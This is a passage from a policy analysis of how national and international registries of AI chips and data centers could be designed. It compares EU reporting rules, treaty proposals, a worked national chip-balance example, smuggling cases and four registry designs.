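The researchers expected gaps in the first year, especially among companies' own data centers just above the threshold. Some countries' data was still arriving when they wrote, months after the September 2024 deadline. The rules also let operators omit figures for energy, water and waste heat from their first report if they could not measure them for technical reasons. For the first two years, colocation operators could estimate how much of their floor space the server data covered.

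Some of the German averages can be checked against each other. The average site had 2,931 kilowatts of installed equipment, which used about 10.5 million kilowatt-hours in the year. That is 41% of the equipment's maximum, which is plausible because servers rarely run at full power all year. But an average can hide large errors at individual sites. The researchers could not look up a suspicious site because their data was anonymised.

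The European Commission published its analysis of the first reports in July 2025 and puts aggregated data on a public dashboard. It says it is preparing a rating scheme for data centers and starting work on minimum performance standards. Ratings would give operators a stronger reason to report, but also a reason to make their figures look better.

### AI developers that report directly to Brussels

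Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest AI models report directly to the Commission, not through a national authority. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or after learning that it will. The law presumes a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. The duty also applies to a company that trains its model in Texas and offers it in Europe.

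Direct reporting to the Commission is easier to run than it would be for chemicals, because few companies can afford the AI training it covers and most of them are well known. Unlike the OPCW, the Commission can also enforce its rules against companies itself.

The Act requires developers to document how much computing power and energy they used in training, but it does not require a register of the data centers where the training took place. A developer's notification to the European Commission and a data center's energy report could therefore cover the same chips without anyone being able to link the two documents.

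China also registers AI services rather than the hardware behind them. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

### What no government is known to collect

Suppose an American cloud company buys 10,000 H100 chips and installs 6,000 in Ohio, 3,000 in Malaysia and 1,000 in Germany. It rents none of them to customers from embargoed countries.

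| Location | What a government learns from these schemes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | nothing, since the cluster reports lapsed | the number, location and use of the chips |
| Malaysia | the supplier reports the transaction to BIS | later changes inside the data center, and how the company uses the chips |
| Germany | the operator reports the site's power and energy use | the number of chips and how the company uses them |

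The place with the most chips has the least reporting. Ohio officials may have seen building plans, and the electricity company knows how much power the site uses, but neither has to send this information to a national register. Even the 2024 proposal would not have covered the Ohio site, because 6,000 chips are far below its threshold.

If the company moved 500 chips from Germany to France, the energy reports might show small changes in installed power at the two sites. They would not show that the same chips had moved, whereas nuclear operators' batch records would show this for nuclear material.

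No government is publicly known to keep records of all the AI chips on its territory like those kept for nuclear material, or to collect regular reports on what large clusters are computing. Governments do not exchange declarations of chip imports and exports either. Customs records cover the shipments, but the international codes group AI chips with other electronics, so officials in two countries could not easily use the records to check whether 3,000 chips shipped from one country had arrived in the other.

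## Should compute registries use the same two-layer design?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds a chip location registry in seven. The proposals differ much more on who should supply the data, and some do not specify whether companies would report to their own governments or to an international body.

The two-layer design looks well suited to finding the many small owners of AI chips, but it is much less suited to convincing the United States and China that neither is hiding a large cluster. A registry could therefore keep national authorities for data centers and take sales records directly from chip makers.

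### Who would report to whom?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. For example, inspectors could compare the identifiers on chips in a data center with a declared inventory, and governments could use customs data to check whether a region imports more than its declared sites need. But the paper leaves the design of the international institution to later work.

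Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) gives governments a clearer role. Each government would regulate its own AI companies, and an international agency would harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry run by the United States and its allies. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centers.

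Belfield contrasts this agency with an earlier proposal for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as existing international bodies do for aviation and money laundering. That body would mainly check whether each country had a good regulator, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and facilities, and might eventually inspect them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed two-layer design. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Owners would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to their domestic authorities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would exclude nearly all private individuals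 but include many small companies and universities.

Each state would then send an international technical body a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location of each cluster, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would also announce any transfer of chips, even within the country, 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. These rules resemble nuclear accounting much more than chemical declarations.

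*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the declarations differently. A state declares the large clusters on its territory, while each data center declares its large users and how much computing each user does. Verifiers check both declarations for omissions. States are also the main parties in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). One state tries to prove that it is complying with an agreement, and another examines the evidence.

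The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not define the national layer. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify "their host government or a designated international body". The compute provider would check the notice before giving the developer access.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that AI developers or data center operators send a central authority a confidential list of their hardware, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. The proposal specifies no national layer, although the list is modeled on the IAEA's physical inventory listing, which reaches the agency through the state. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

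### What a national authority would add

As with chemicals, an international registry would depend on governments to compel companies. Scher and colleagues point out that a government can obtain sales and financial records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send the police after smugglers. It can also pay owners to move small clusters into monitored buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public information to estimate that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI also identified the facilities that housed 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A national authority that could demand invoices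 and delivery addresses should be able to locate many more chips.

National authorities could also filter out trade secrets, as they do for chemicals. A competitor could use the number of chips at a site to estimate how large a model its owner can train, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even location and capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check samples of sales records rather than all of them.

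Companies' fears can affect whether a treaty includes inspections at all. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it was worried about trade secrets. AI companies might fight a registry for the same reason, and their governments could offer them a national filter in response.

Some of the agencies and data that a compute registry would need already exist. American exporters, for example, file electronic records of their shipments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can read (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the same paper, describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and says that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would not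 completely solve the problem. Without new staff, BIS probably wouldn't have time to check the entries in a registry.

Countries could also start on their own and link their registries later. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence in which the United States and China first make limited declarations about hardware. The two then exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centers, while other countries volunteer simpler figures. Binding limits and full registers come only after that. The IAEA also developed gradually. Belfield notes that it was thirteen years old when states agreed on INFCIRC/153.

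Linking the registries would be much easier if countries recorded the same things from the start. The lapsed American proposal measured clusters in operations per second, while the European energy reports measure equipment in kilowatts, so nobody could add the two sets of figures. A short common record of each chip's model, serial number, owner and site would avoid this, even if countries shared only totals at first.

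### How chips differ from chemicals

As with chemicals, national totals hide little when a few companies dominate. Suppose a country declares 650,000 chips and company A owns 400,000 of them. Company A can subtract its own chips and learn that everyone else has 250,000. If company B is the only other large owner, A has a good estimate of B's capacity. And if there are only a few important owners, they could arguably report directly to the international body. Belfield thinks governance of the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten companies.

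This is a good argument for a registry that covers only the largest clusters, but it becomes much weaker as the threshold falls. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips could sit in an ordinary commercial building, where a tax inspector is more likely to come across it than a satellite analyst. An international body could probably deal with the owners itself if the threshold were 10,000 chips, but would need national authorities to find them if it were 16.

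A more serious difficulty is that governments compete in AI themselves. A government that sees AI as a source of military power could gain a lot from an undeclared cluster, whereas a ministry usually gains nothing when a domestic chemical plant declares too little. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. If an intelligence agency owns and runs a cluster, there is no private operator who might report it, and the national authority would have to expose its own government's secret to declare it.

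Direct reporting would not solve this problem, because a government that can hide its own cluster can also order a company to leave one out of its report. The Iraqi and Syrian cases showed that inspectors need evidence the state does not control. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services as well as shared inspections. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate sources of assurance, including security features in chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

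The monitoring devices are not ready, though. Harack and colleagues think states would need a few years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data center computations.

Yearly declarations, like those for chemicals, would also be too infrequent for a compute registry. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s need less than three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that their proposed treaty would allow for training a model. An owner could assemble a cluster, train a model and split the cluster up again between two declarations.

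Companies can report more often than once a year under the two-layer design. Nuclear reports are often monthly, and the draft treaty combines 90-day updates with advance notice of transfers. National authorities could pass on changes faster if companies' inventory systems reported them automatically. However often the owner updates it, an inventory cannot show what the chips are computing. Fast reports would help to catch chips that are moved without permission, but enforcing a limit on training would also require monitoring inside the data centers.

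### When the site, operator and customer are in three countries

A chemical plant and its operator normally answer to the government of the country where the plant stands. Cloud computing can involve several governments. Suppose an American company runs a data center in Brazil and rents 5,000 of its chips to an AI developer in Japan. Brazil has authority over the site, the United States can claim authority over the operator, and Japan can regulate the developer.

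Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied how often such claims might overlap. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Companies from the host country accounted for 11%. The researchers then combined their result with a market study that put 54% of the world's capacity in the United States:

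**54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%**

The American government might therefore be able to claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, through either the site or the operator. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a measure of computing power, and the researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment. Their data also ends in 2024 and probably misses much of China's capacity, which would make the estimate too high.

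A legal claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both legally require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Whether a government gets the data still depends on its power to enforce the law, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country. Brazil might object, for example, if an American company told the US government about a site in Brazil without telling the Brazilian government.

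With a compute registry, two governments might count the same chips, or each might leave the counting to the other. AI developers could also exploit the confusion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that they might rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on where hardware is.

The host country should probably be responsible for declaring the hardware, because its officials can visit the building and chemical sites already follow this rule. The operator would also send a copy of its inventory to its home government, which would use it only as a check and leave the chips out of its own total. If Brazil declared 5,000 chips at an American company's site and the company reported 5,600 to Washington, the international body could ask both governments about the other 600. The operator would keep records of its customers and report very large jobs to both governments.

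This would turn a legal complication into a second source of evidence. But it would work only for sites with foreign operators, so it would add nothing for a Chinese company's data center in China. Customer records also would not cover a company that buys chips and runs them in its own building, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, this kind of computing does not pass through any intermediary.

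### A national chip balance

MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification paper recommends tracking chips more than data centers, because many data centers do not train AI and the supply chain for chips is easier to secure. A state that tracked chips could check its own register with a calculation much like the nuclear material balance.

Take a hypothetical country that makes no AI chips of its own. It had 500,000 at the start of the year, imported 200,000, exported 20,000 and retired 30,000. It should now have:

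**500,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 − 30,000 = 650,000**

The declarations from its data centers add up to only 610,000. The missing 40,000 chips are about 6% of the expected total. Chips come in whole units, so imprecise measurement can't explain the difference as it might at a nuclear plant. Either some of the records are wrong or incomplete, or some of the chips are at undeclared locations.

| Possible explanation | How it could produce the gap | How to check |
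|---|---|---|
| Chips not yet installed | importers and distributors still have 40,000 in warehouses | stock lists and visits to the warehouses |
| Small owners | 5,000 owners have eight chips each, below the threshold | resellers' customer lists |
| Wrong unit | an operator with 5,700 eight-chip servers enters the number of servers, which leaves out 39,900 chips | purchase records |
| Broken chips | operators delete failed chips before the authority records them as retired | repair records and a count of the broken chips |
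| Wrong opening figure | the country had only 460,000 chips at the start of the year | older sales records |
| Unreported exports | a reseller sends chips abroad without telling customs | serial numbers that turn up in other countries |
| Undeclared cluster | a company or the government leaves out a site | electricity data, satellite images and inspections |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Most are innocent, but smuggling is a realistic possibility. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of a Californian server business. According to the indictment, more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. If such servers entered Malaysia legally and left without an export record, they would appear in its chip balance as imports that never reached a data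 center.

Chip makers' sales records could narrow the possibilities. The authority would first compare totals. The country's own books show that it started the year with 500,000 chips and imported 200,000, for a total of 700,000. If manufacturers' records could account for only 660,000, the missing 40,000 were probably never in the country, and the error would be in the opening figure or the import data.

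If the sales records also came to 700,000, the authority would need serial numbers. It would cross off every chip that a data center, exporter or recycler had listed, then ask the buyers where the remaining 40,000 were. Suppose 12,000 are in a distributor's warehouse, 9,000 belong to small owners, 4,000 are broken, and the other 15,000 went to a reseller that cannot explain what happened to them. The authority would then have to investigate one company instead of searching the whole country. The investigation would be urgent, because 15,000 H100s in one cluster could reach the draft treaty's training limit in less than a day.

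Real sales records would be messier. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy directly from chip designers such as Nvidia, and others from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Others go through distributors, which usually sell to many small, scattered resellers. Nvidia's records might therefore end with a server builder in another country. The authority would also need records from the server builders and distributors, and some resellers might have lost or forged theirs. American export filings would help only partly, because they show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it still has.

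A country's records can also appear correct when equipment is missing. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men with links to Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment already sent to China. An inspector who read only the labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work and looking for signs of tampering with the labels.

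The balance would also miss chips smuggled into the country and put in a hidden data center. Nobody would have recorded them as imports or declared them at a site, so they would not affect either total. They might still leave a gap in the balance of the country they came from, so chip balances would be most useful if many countries prepared them and one body could compare the serial numbers.

Sales records are good evidence against an importing government because companies in other countries keep them. They are less convincing for the United States, because it could put pressure on Nvidia, which is based there. Foreign suppliers' records could help inspectors check Nvidia's. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If Nvidia's recorded sales were much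 lower than these suppliers' deliveries suggested, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference. For chips that China produced entirely at home, no foreign company would have comparable records.

### Four possible designs

Nobody has yet run an international compute registry, so the ratings below are judgements based on the proposals and on the chemical and nuclear systems.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Resistance to state deception | Political feasibility |
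|---|---|---|---|---|
| National totals only | usually slow, though states could agree on frequent updates | good for small owners, poor if one or two companies dominate | very weak | highest |
| Facility data passed on by the state | medium, for example every 90 days | medium, since the international body learns where the chips are | medium if inspectors can visit, weak otherwise | medium |
| Regional or mutual body | medium once it exists, but slow to set up | low between rivals, because each sees the other's sites | strongest against one member cheating alone | fair among allies, low between the United States and China |
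| Direct reporting by companies | potentially fastest | depends on the international body's own rules | weak for government clusters, somewhat better for private ones | lowest |

National totals would be the easiest to agree on, but they are also the easiest to falsify. In the example above, an official who wanted to hide the missing 40,000 chips could declare a total of 650,000. With facility data, the same official would have to assign the chips to particular buildings, where an inspector could count them. The official might get away with it if inspections were rare, but any visit could expose the false figures. Totals would still be a reasonable first step, as long as national authorities kept the serial numbers and site records behind them.

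The existing two-layer systems would extend most naturally to data about compute facilities. Companies would not have to deal with an unfamiliar foreign body. The main weakness is that a state could leave a whole site out of its declaration, as Iraq did.

A mutual body would make it harder for either side to leave out a site because, as in the Argentine-Brazilian system, each country's inspectors would have a strong reason to look carefully at the other's facilities. The draft treaty contains elements of this, since American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above a much lower limit of 10²² operations. But these inspectors would also be well placed to steal secrets. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of American export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. An agency without China would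 be easier to create, but it could not reassure its members about Chinese clusters or reassure China about theirs.

If companies reported directly to an international body, their declarations would not be delayed at the national authority. A company could also contradict its government, though few would dare to. Unlike the European Commission, a new global body would have to ask governments for the power to fine companies, and some of those governments would want to control what it learned.

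Chip makers are better suited to direct reporting than data centers. There are only a few of them, they already keep detailed sales records, and their customers are in many countries. If they sent these records to the international body while data centers reported through their governments, the body would have two sets of figures from different sources. Krawec recommends overlapping information for AI verification because the IAEA relies on comparing what states report with what it learns elsewhere. To hide the 40,000 chips, an importing government would have to falsify its own register and persuade foreign chip makers to change their records.

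The hardest part would be getting the United States to agree. An international body with access to Nvidia's records could see how many American chips went to each buyer, including American companies with military contracts. Washington might accept this if inspectors could see only serial numbers and destination countries at first, and had to give a reason before asking for a buyer's name. China would have to accept the same rules for Huawei.
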